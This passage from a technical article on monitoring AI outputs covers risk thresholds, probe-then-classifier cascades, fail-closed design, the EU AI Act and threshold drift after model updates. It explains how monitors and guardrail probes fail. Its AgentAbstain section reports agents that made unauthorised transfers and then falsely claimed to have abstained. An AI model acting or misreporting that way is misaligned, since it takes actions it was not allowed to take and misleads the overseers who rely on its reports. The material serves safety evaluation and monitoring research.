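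Podolinsky and colleagues don't report the lead time in seconds. An alarm at the moment of the mistake counts as much as one five seconds earlier, so the 58.1% includes failures that nobody could have prevented. On the real robot, they had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, too few to certify both limits.

### Stopping a robot is also an action

A text generator that stops partway leaves an unfinished text, but a robot that does so may leave a dangerous physical situation. A walking robot can fall over, a vehicle can block traffic, and an arm can drop its load or hold something hot next to a person. The risks also depend on whether the robot stops by cutting the power or by holding its current position.

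The threshold should therefore depend on what stopping would do at that moment. Suppose a failure does 100 units of harm and stopping would prevent it. If stopping does 1 unit of harm when the gripper is empty and 30 when it holds a pan of hot oil, the robot should stop when the chance of failure exceeds 1% in the first case and 30% in the second. With a single threshold of 10%, it would stop too late with the empty gripper and too readily with the pan. Davidov and colleagues suggest a similar extension for text, in which the reward for stopping depends on how much of the answer has been generated.

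Podolinsky and colleagues' probe also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a poor grip or the wrong object, so that the operator can choose whether to stop, retry or hand over to a person. They demonstrate some corrections, such as nudging the gripper towards its target, but don't measure how often these work.

### Image and design generators

A generated image, like a caption, usually has no single right version to compare it with, so people often check instead whether the generator gives consistent results.

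Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, do this for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Their score takes four steps to compute:

1. Estimate how uncertain the weights in the model's last layer are, given the limited training data.
2. Draw five slightly different sets of weights and generate an image with each, starting from the same noise.
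3. Turn each image into a vector with CLIP, the model that matches images with text.
4. Measure how much the vectors differ.

The score is low if the images all show much the same thing and high if they show different things, in which case the image from the original weights is probably poor. Comparing CLIP vectors works better than comparing pixels, because two images can look nearly identical to a person and still differ in most of their pixels.

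This score uses repeated samples, not the generator's hidden states. CLIP's vectors are hidden states of a second model, so the method resembles an observer probe that needs no labels. It requires five extra images for each one delivered, unless the operator uses one of Jazbec and colleagues' shortcuts. Because it needs finished images, the operator can use it to withhold an image but not to stop generation partway. BayesDiff, an earlier method, tracks uncertainty throughout denoising, which would suit early stopping better. However, it measures that uncertainty in pixels, and Jazbec and colleagues report that it is worse at filtering out poor images.

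In their test, a wrong output is a low-quality image, but nobody labels individual images as good or bad. They generate 12,000 images, keep the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty, and compare these as a group with real images. The measures include precision, the share of generated images that resemble the real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble the generated ones. A filter that discards everything unusual could raise precision but lower recall, because it would also remove good images of rare subjects.

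A test of this kind can show that a score improves the collection, but it doesn't provide a selective risk or a false-alarm rate, since both require a verdict on each output. Keeping the best 10,000 of 12,000 images also fixes the coverage at 83% without measuring how many poor images remain. An operator who wants to limit errors must first define an unacceptable output. For images, people could judge whether each one matches its prompt and has no visible defects. For a generator that designs mechanical parts, an unacceptable output could be one that fails an engineering check, such as a bracket that bends too far under a stated load. Many different designs can pass such a check, but each one either passes or fails, so the operator can calibrate a threshold in the usual way.

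## What should the system do when the threshold is crossed?

When the risk score crosses the threshold, software outside the model should take an action chosen in advance. It can withhold the output, add a warning, run a second check, switch to a simpler method or pass the case to a person.

### Keeping the rule outside the model

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design that separates proposing an output, scoring it and acting on the score. A "Proposer" generates an output or a plan. A "Safety Oracle" returns a safety score and a measure of how uncertain that score is. An enforcement layer compares both with thresholds, acts and logs the result. The Oracle contains none of the organisation's rules, so the organisation can change a threshold without retraining the Proposer or the Oracle.

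The enforcement layer also uses a number called audit coverage uncertainty, which is high when few people have checked cases of the same kind. Its example policy is short:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Either uncertainty is at or above its threshold | Withhold or halt, and queue the case for an audit |
| Both uncertainties are acceptable and the score is unsafe | Block |
| Both uncertainties are acceptable and the score is safe | Deliver, and perhaps audit later |

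Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine. If the hospital has verified very few replies of this kind, the layer sends the draft for review even when the score is safe. This distinguishes replies that are untested from replies that are probably wrong. Malomgré and Simoens provide working code and two demonstrations, but acknowledge that they can't yet show evidence for every use they propose.

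*AgentAbstain* gives a practical reason not to let a model enforce the rule on itself. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and abstain in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record. The table shows what 17 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did when they should have abstained.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
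|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Acted and did not claim to have held back | 19.7% |
| Acted and then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The last row contains the 115 runs mentioned earlier, 98 of which were on tasks that involved changing something, such as a booking or a file. On such tasks, GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have held back in 10.1% of runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%. Both models made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

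Giving the agent the relevant information often didn't help. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned that reason.

*AgentAbstain* checks the record of tool calls after the run, but a real gate has to act before a call takes effect and distinguish the calls that matter. The benchmark sorts its 541 tools by whether they look something up, validate something or change something, and only 176 are in the last group. A gate on those 176 would let the agent read freely and check the risk score only before an action with consequences. The results don't show that a gate based on hidden states would have blocked the right calls.

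### Choosing an action

| Action | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Deliver | An error is so unlikely that checking would cost more than it saves |
| Deliver with a warning | The user can check the output before relying on it, as with a draft |
| Run a second check | A slower but more accurate check exists, and the output can wait |
| Use a fallback | A simpler method gives an acceptable result, such as a fixed reply or the last approved setting |
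| Pass to a person | A mistake would be costly, and someone qualified can respond in time |
| Give no result | No alternative is good enough, and a wrong output would do more harm than none |

A warning is the weakest protective action because the wrong output still reaches the user. It does nothing if other software reads the output and ignores the warning. Withholding the output is safer, but the system should explain why it is withholding the output. The agent held back silently in 17.8% of runs, and a user who gets no explanation can't tell an abstention from a crash. Agents can also ask the user to clarify the request, which *AgentAbstain* counts as abstaining.

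Chow's rule extends to more than two actions. Suppose that a wrong output costs 100 units, that a person's review costs 8 and always finds the right answer, and that an automatic second check costs 1. The second check passes every correct output and catches 80% of wrong ones, which then go to the person. If the chance of an error is p, the expected costs are:

- deliver: 100p
- run the second check: 1 + p × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 100) = 1 + 26.4p
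- pass straight to a person: 8

Delivering the answer has the lowest expected loss when the risk p is below about 1.4%, and running the second check does when p is between 1.4% and 26.5%. Above that, the system should skip the check and send the answer straight to the human reviewer. One risk score therefore needs two thresholds here. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and accounting for this would raise the second threshold.

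Someone also has to be responsible for each action. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that an organisation should give a system more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action specified in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to. For a classifier of medical scans, the signal could be a risk score above 26.5%, the action could be a review by the radiologist on duty, and the person responsible could be the head of radiology. Their argument is conceptual and they don't test it, but the requirement is sensible because, if nobody is responsible, a system can keep sending cases to a queue that nobody reads.

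### How a two-stage cascade works

Running a compute-heavy check on every output is often impractical. A cascade runs a lightweight check on every output and the compute-heavy one only on the outputs that the first check flags.

In this example, 400 of 1,000,000 requests lead to bad outputs. The first stage flags 5% of all outputs, including 95% of the bad ones. The second stage withholds 2% of the flagged outputs, including 90% of the bad ones among them.

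| | All outputs | Bad outputs | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000,000 | 400 | 999,600 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 50,000 | 380 | 49,620 |
| Withheld by the second stage | 1,000 | 342 | 658 |

The system withholds 0.1% of outputs and catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the bad ones. It delivers 58 bad outputs, 20 because the first stage missed them and 38 because the second did. It withholds only 0.07% of good outputs, but these make up about two thirds of everything withheld because bad outputs are rare.

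This cascade can't catch more than 95% of bad outputs, because the second stage can't recover anything the first one missed. The 90% also has to be measured on flagged outputs. If the second stage instead catches 90% of all bad outputs when run alone, the cascade could catch anywhere from 85% to 90%. It catches 90% if the second stage also misses everything the first one misses, and 85% if the two stages never miss the same output.

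Checking one output takes c₁ + f × c₂ compute on average, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute each stage uses per output and f is the share of outputs that the first stage flags. If the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the second and flags 5% of outputs, the two stages together use 6% as much compute as running the second stage on every output.

### Cascades at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have both built cascades that start with a probe on a language model's hidden states. These cascades screen for harmful content rather than mistakes, but they are useful examples of how to act on a hidden-state score at scale.

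Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in January 2026:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe scores its hidden states at each token, and the system smooths the scores with a running average.
2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system sends the prompt and the reply to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.
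3. The system combines the two scores and refuses the request if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a score before its conversion to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1. The classifier's score alone converts to 0.27, but the combined score is 0.65, which converts to 0.66. The probe therefore still influences the decision after it has flagged an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than those of two separate classifiers did with each other, which is a good reason to keep both.

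The system ran on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real requests without affecting what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, and as an 87% drop from the original system. But Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so it could include some harmful ones. The drop is 87% relative to the original system's published rate of 0.38%, but much smaller relative to the version of that design in their comparison, which refused 0.073% of production traffic.

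| System | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it but uses much less compute. The compute formula explains most of the last reduction. In the previous cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and flags 5.5%, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth as much. The cascade contributed less to the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8, because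 a more efficient classifier had already cut compute by a factor of three.

For a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% extra compute if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, since the classifier would use the same amount.

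In Google's cascade, the probe can settle a case in either direction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a probe to find prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds:

- at or below the lower threshold, treat the prompt as harmless
- at or above the upper threshold, treat it as harmful
- in between, let Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, decide

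With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, only prompts that score between them would go to Flash. This saves compute on obvious cases, but if the probe wrongly scores a harmless request as clearly harmful, the system can block it without Flash checking it. In Anthropic's design, the probe can't trigger a refusal before the classifier has run.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The error rate gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. *Exstill* (2026) gives the 8% as a share of traffic, but it is a test result. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost at least 8% as much as sending all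 of them, unless those prompts are unusually short. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public version of Gemini.

*Exstill* also describes a cascade at OpenAI for content related to biological misuse. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and then a reasoning model decides whether the user can see the response. Nothing in that description suggests that either stage uses hidden states.

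A cascade that catches wrong answers would probably need to send far more outputs to the second stage than one that catches harmful requests. Harmful requests are rare, but a language model may get 20% of its answers wrong. A first stage that flags 5% of answers would then catch only a quarter of the errors, even if every answer it flagged were wrong. The low flag rates at Anthropic and Google are therefore a poor guide to how much compute it would take to catch wrong answers.

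### Giving no result: IDx-DR

IDx-DR is a classifier that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 for use without a specialist's review. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it gives one of two results, but only if the images are good enough. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, which describes a later version, lists "insufficient quality" as a separate output.

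Nothing in these descriptions indicates that the quality check uses hidden states, so IDx-DR is only an example of what a system can do when it abstains, not of how hidden states can trigger that decision. Stating the reason also helps, because a clinic that knows the photograph was inadequate can take another one or send the patient to a specialist.

The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The system could process the images of 96.1% of patients (the imageability rate), so about 4 in 100 got no result. The trial treated this rate as a separate endpoint, alongside the share of diseased patients detected (87.2%) and the share of healthy patients cleared (90.7%).

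It is unclear from the trial's abstract whether the 87.2% detection rate includes patients without a result, which could determine whether the system met its target of more than 85%. Suppose the rate covers only patients with a result, and 39 of every 1,000 patients with the disease got no result. The system then detects 87.2% of the other 961, or 838 people. If the 39 count as missed, the detection rate is 83.8%, which is below the target. If they count as detected because the clinic refers them to a specialist, it is 87.7%. A rule for abstaining should therefore specify in advance how to count abstentions.

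### When the monitor itself breaks

A monitor can crash, time out or return something that isn't a number. A fail-open system then delivers the output unchecked, while a fail-closed system withholds it or sends it elsewhere.

*HydroJEV* (2026) describes a fail-closed design for water networks. A fast screen examines sensor data and can settle a case only by classifying it as harmless, because dismissing a real attack or fault is the most serious mistake. In one version, a second method also has to agree. All other cases go to a slower language model for review. If the fast screen returns no answer, the system always sends the case for review.

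Failing closed can withhold many good outputs to stop very few bad ones. Suppose the first stage of the million-request cascade is down for 0.1% of requests. Failing closed withholds all 1,000 of them, which roughly doubles the number of outputs withheld. If the failures are random, failing open delivers only 0.4 bad outputs on average. Failing closed makes sense here only if a bad output is extremely harmful.

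Monitor failures are often not random. A very long or strange input may cause the monitor to time out, and the model may also be more likely to get that input wrong. The operator should therefore measure the error rate on inputs that break the monitor before deciding to fail open.

Each stage needs its own rule. If the second stage is down and the system withholds everything the first stage flags, it withholds 50,000 outputs per million instead of 1,000. A compromise is to withhold flagged outputs only for high-stakes uses and deliver the rest with a warning. For a robot, the fallback has to be a tested, controlled stop.

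A system can also fail open by accident. An invalid calculation such as 0/0 results in the value "not a number", and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. With the rule "withhold if r > τ", an invalid score therefore lets the output through. With "deliver if r ≤ τ, otherwise withhold", the same score leads to abstention. The two rules are identical for every valid score, so ordinary tests won't reveal the difference, but deliberately switching the monitor off and feeding it invalid scores will.

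### What to record for each decision

A log should let someone who wasn't there work out what the system did and why. For one decision, it should hold:

- the time and an identifier for the request
- the input and the proposed output, or a secure reference to them
- the versions of the model, the probe and the threshold rule
- the risk score, the threshold and any score from a second stage
- whether each component responded, and any error it returned
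- the action that the system took, recorded by the software that carried it out
- the owner of the rule, and the name and decision of any reviewer
- whether the output turned out to be right or wrong, once someone knows

Malomgré and Simoens store such records in a list that components can add to but not change. Each record links to the ones it came from, so a person can trace why the system blocked something. A version number is essential because thresholds change, and the same score might lead to a different action a month later.

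The log also has to cover delivered outputs. An operator who reviews only the withheld ones can learn how many were false alarms, but not the selective risk, which is the error rate among delivered outputs. The operator can estimate that rate by checking a random sample of delivered outputs.

Storing the hidden state lets someone recompute the score later. One vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number, or 8 gigabytes for a million requests. Storing a vector of that size for every layer and token would take about 59 megabytes for the 36-layer model and 200-token answer described earlier, or 59 terabytes for a million such answers. Storing only the vector that the score uses is a reasonable compromise.

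### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education and access to essential services, as well as some built into regulated products. Two of its provisions are directly relevant to abstention, though neither mentions hidden states, risk thresholds or a duty to abstain.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

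- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

Passing flagged outputs to a person can help meet these requirements, but the person must also be able to reject outputs that the monitor didn't flag. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

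In the text from before the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is one way to meet the requirement but isn't mandatory. An operator who relies on abstention would do well to declare coverage along with accuracy, although the article doesn't require it.

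These requirements don't apply to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law.

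## Do scores and thresholds hold after deployment?

A risk score often still ranks wrong outputs above right ones after deployment, but its threshold can stop working. The threshold's guarantees assume exchangeable data, and a new kind of input or a new model version can break that assumption. An operator therefore has to keep checking both the score and the threshold.

### Two ways to fail

After deployment, wrong outputs may no longer tend to score higher than right ones. Even if they still do, scores may shift up or down overall, so that the old threshold withholds too many outputs or too few.

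To illustrate the second failure, suppose a system abstains when the score is above 15, and all the scores later rise or fall by 3.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Withheld at a threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 16, 17 | Both wrong outputs |
| All scores 3 higher | 14, 15, 16, 17 | 19, 20 | Both wrong outputs and two right ones |
| All scores 3 lower | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 13, 14 | Nothing |

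The AUROC is 1 in every row because both wrong outputs score above all the right ones. Moving the threshold to 18 fixes the second row, and moving it to 12 fixes the third. The failure in the third row is more dangerous because users get an answer every time and have no reason to complain.

A new threshold can't help if the score no longer ranks wrong outputs above right ones. Suppose the right outputs scored 11, 14, 16 and 17 and the wrong ones 12 and 13. A threshold low enough to withhold both wrong outputs would also withhold three of the four right ones. The operator would need a different score, for example from a retrained probe.

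### Replacing the model under a fixed probe

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured what happens when a developer replaces a language model but keeps the old probe and threshold. Each probe was a logistic regression that detected harmful prompts from the average hidden state at one layer, with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

The experiment covered 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Phi and Tulu families. Six of the seven updates in the first group went from a base model, which only continues text, to the version trained to follow instructions. Most of the nine updates in the second group started from models that already followed instructions. Two updates were tested on two datasets each, for a total of 18 tests. The table shows six of these tests.

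| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
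| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 differs slightly from 15.12 / 1.01 because it is an average of ratios over 1,000 random divisions of the prompts. In the last row, the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts. The AUROC barely changed, moving by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

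The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group. In the second group, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so these results don't show that later updates are safer. Using the hidden state at the last position of the prompt instead of the average across positions, and choosing the layer again, changed the conclusion for three updates in the second group.

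Thresholds set for a lower false-alarm rate are more fragile. The rate doubled or halved in 11 of the 18 tests with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, and in 6 with thresholds set for 5%. This is expected if the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, because the same rise in scores then multiplies a low false-alarm rate by more than a high one. A 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new mean, and 9.2% of harmless prompts exceed it, about nine times the target. With a 5% threshold, the same rise puts 26% of harmless prompts above it, about five times the target.

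Real scores can also spread out. In the second group, the new mean and spread of the harmless scores were enough to reproduce the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. They were enough for only 17 of the 22 combinations where the rate changed substantially, and the mean alone was enough for 9 of those 22.

Even a little fine-tuning can push the false-alarm rate far above its target. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data raised the rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target, while 25 steps on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times. The rate didn't rise steadily with more training, so an operator can't assume that a small update is harmless. Each result comes from a single training run, though. Moving the unchanged model to another type of GPU altered the rate by at most about 0.3%.

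### Finding and repairing a moved threshold

An AUROC alarm that flagged any fall of 0.05 or any value below 0.70 found only 1.9% of the damaged combinations in the first group. A simple check works better. The operator runs a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and counts how many score above the old threshold. This found 93.6% of the damaged combinations and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others.

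The same prompts can be used to reset the threshold, without new labels. Setting a new 1% threshold from 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate in each of the nine tests of the first group back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble the ones the system receives, and resetting the threshold doesn't restore the share of harmful prompts caught. For the Mistral model in the first row, that share was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

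A more elaborate repair maps the new model's hidden states back onto the old model's and keeps the old threshold. AUROC stayed high, but one version of the repair missed the target false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test of the first group, and the other did so in six of nine.

The simple repair needs more work when the score predicts wrong answers. Labels on harmful prompts can be reused after an update, but labels on answers can't, because the new model may get right what the old one got wrong. The stored inputs are enough if the operator only wants to limit how many ordinary inputs the system abstains on. To limit the selective risk, someone has to collect and grade the new model's answers. Grading is fairly easy for questions with stored reference answers and slow when it requires human judgement.

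### Robot monitors in a new setting

Both failures occur in robot monitors. In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained failure detectors on one robot model or environment, then applied them to another without changing the threshold. Several detectors read the robot model's hidden states. Because hidden states differ in size between models, they also tested versions that first compress each state to seven numbers.

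Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs cleared, so a detector that always or never raises the alarm scores 0.50. The table shows three cases in which the scores still ranked runs well but the threshold no longer worked.

| Detector | Move | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, compressed | From simulation to a real arm putting a block in a cup | 0.86 | 0.53 |
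| SAFE, compressed | From simulation to a real arm with a different model, placing a cup | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| FIPER, compressed | From one robot model to another in the same simulation | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The two measures are not fully comparable. AUROC uses the highest score in each run, while balanced accuracy is averaged over ten stages, including early ones when failures are harder to detect. But in familiar settings, the compressed SAFE detector averaged 0.85 on the first measure and 0.79 on the second, so the difference between the measures can't explain a fall to 0.53. Yang and colleagues conclude that the level of the scores had shifted. Choosing a new threshold using a few runs from the new setting would test that explanation directly.

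After compression, another detector, Fail-Detect, no longer ranked runs correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.32 across the three moves, which means it tended to score successful runs higher than failed ones, so no choice of threshold would have made it useful.

Tri-Info's own detector did much better, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.81 after the moves and 0.83 in familiar settings. It uses the hidden states to estimate how varied the robot's recent actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions are tied to what the robot observes, rather than classifying the hidden states directly. These three quantities may mean much the same thing for different robots, which would explain why the old threshold still worked. The result is promising, but Yang and colleagues refitted the compression step on unlabelled runs from each new setting, including the test runs,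 and the two sets of real runs contained only 60 and 120.

### Certified thresholds when the inputs change

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how badly certified thresholds fail on inputs unlike the calibration data. It used two sizes of the language model Qwen3 to choose among listed options, for example to identify what a bank customer wants.

They fine-tuned each model three times and tested each version in nine changed environments, for a total of 27 tests per model. The changes included new subjects, different proportions of each answer, requests that no option covered, and options that were reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered inputs. Every rule in the table except the conformal sets used a threshold certified at 90% confidence with Learn then Test's fixed order. Each cell gives the average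 coverage, average error rate and number of tests in which the error rate exceeded 10%.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, mixed calibration data | 43.4%, 16.0%, 15 of 27 | 55.5%, 7.7%, 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 53.6%, 24.5%, 14 of 27 | 73.8%, 12.1%, 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, mixed calibration data | 37.9%, 6.4%, 5 of 27 | 55.8%, 4.8%, 3 of 27 |
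| Learned uncertainty score, ordinary calibration data | 35.4%, 5.3%, 4 of 27 | 61.2%, 6.6%, 6 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV rule | 33.3%, 5.2%, 4 of 27 | 60.1%, 6.2%, 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds for every input | 32.8%, 5.8%, 3 of 27 | 52.7%, 3.8%, 2 of 27 |

The conformal sets did badly partly because they limit how often the set of plausible options leaves out the right one. That limit does little to control the error rate when only one option remains.

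The choice of score made a large difference for the smaller model. With the same calibration data and certification, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 tests using the highest probability and in 5 using the learned score. Yet the two scores ranked errors almost equally well within each environment, with areas under the risk-coverage curve of 0.229 and 0.228. They differed in how well one threshold suited every environment. A highest probability of 0.5 is the lowest possible with two options, but may reflect a clear preference with 77. The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two, and Saeed and colleagues think this is why its threshold carried over better.

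The calibration data also mattered, but less predictably. The mixed set included two other tasks, science questions and emotion labelling, as stand-ins for future changes. Leaving these out raised the number of tests over the target from three to six for the larger model but lowered it from five to four for the smaller one. Certifying one threshold on ordinary data and another on the stand-ins, then applying the stricter one everywhere, gave the fewest failures, but it lowered the larger model's coverage by 7.4 points compared with the full rule. Saeed and colleagues noticed this option only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

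The full rule uses the distance between hidden states to choose which threshold to apply to an input, but this hardly changed the results. As a predictor of errors, the distance had an AUROC of 0.54 on one model and 0.50 on the other. This fits the earlier finding that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily produce a wrong output.

The 27 tests behind these counts reuse the same items, so they aren't independent. A rule can also avoid failures by not answering. At a target of 5%, the full rule had no failures, but it answered none of the changed inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. On the banking requests and a set of financial tweets, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of choices were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have met the target while answering a useful share of the inputs.

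### What a steady abstention rate hides

The abstention rate is the easiest thing to monitor because it needs no labels, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to investigate. If a system normally withholds 5% of 10,000 daily outputs and the inputs are independent, chance alone will usually keep the daily rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

When the live abstention rate changes, replaying a fixed set of stored inputs helps to find the cause. If their scores have changed, something in the system has changed, such as the model, the prompt template or the numeric precision. If their scores are the same, the live inputs are probably different.

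The risk can change even when the abstention rate stays steady. Suppose a country changes a tax rate after the model is trained. The same questions still produce the same hidden states, scores and abstentions, but some answers that used to be right are now wrong. The abstention rate can also stay steady because two changes cancel out, for example if the questions get harder while the scores drift downwards.

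A rule that holds the abstention rate steady can be worse, because it can't flag more prompts when more of them are harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tests one such rule, which sets the new threshold so that it flags the same share of live traffic as before. Suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful and the probe catches 40% of those, with false alarms on 1% of the rest, so that it flags about 1.4% of all traffic. If harmful prompts rise to 5% of traffic and the rule still flags 1.4%, it can catch at most 28% of them, even with perfect scores. If they rise to 25%, it can catch at most 5.6%. On the dataset used for seven of the paper's nine tests, the rule caught 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts when they made up 5% of traffic, and 3.7% to 5.0% when they made up 25%.

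An alarm doesn't always mean that the risk has gone up. Saeed and colleagues found that counting how often a model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of the changes in the proportions of the answers. Monitors of confidence and hidden states missed these changes, but the changes didn't make the models less accurate.

Every check without labels must assume something about how its measurements relate to errors. For example, *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned representation of operating conditions to test whether a physical system such as a power grid still meets a safety limit. Its guarantee requires that safe and unsafe conditions each keep approximately the same distribution in that representation when operating conditions change.

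### Grading a random sample

The operator can estimate selective risk from a random sample of delivered outputs, but not from user complaints, which leave out errors that nobody notices.

The sample has to be large enough to show that the error rate is below the limit. If the limit is 5% and reviewers grade 50 outputs a month, even a month with no errors gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8%, so a sample of that size can't confirm that the system meets the limit. With 400 outputs and 12 errors, the observed rate is 3% and the upper bound is about 4.8%, just under the limit.

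Reviewers should also grade some of the withheld outputs. The operator can estimate the effect of a stricter threshold from delivered outputs alone, but estimating the effect of a looser one requires grades for outputs that were withheld because they scored above the current threshold.

The graded outputs can then serve as a new calibration set. Using only the most recent ones keeps the set close to current conditions but makes it smaller and the bound looser. Each recalibration also brings a new chance of setting the threshold too leniently. If that chance is 5% each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one bad threshold in a year is 46%. An operator who wants 95% confidence for the whole year can divide the 5% by 12.

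### The threshold record

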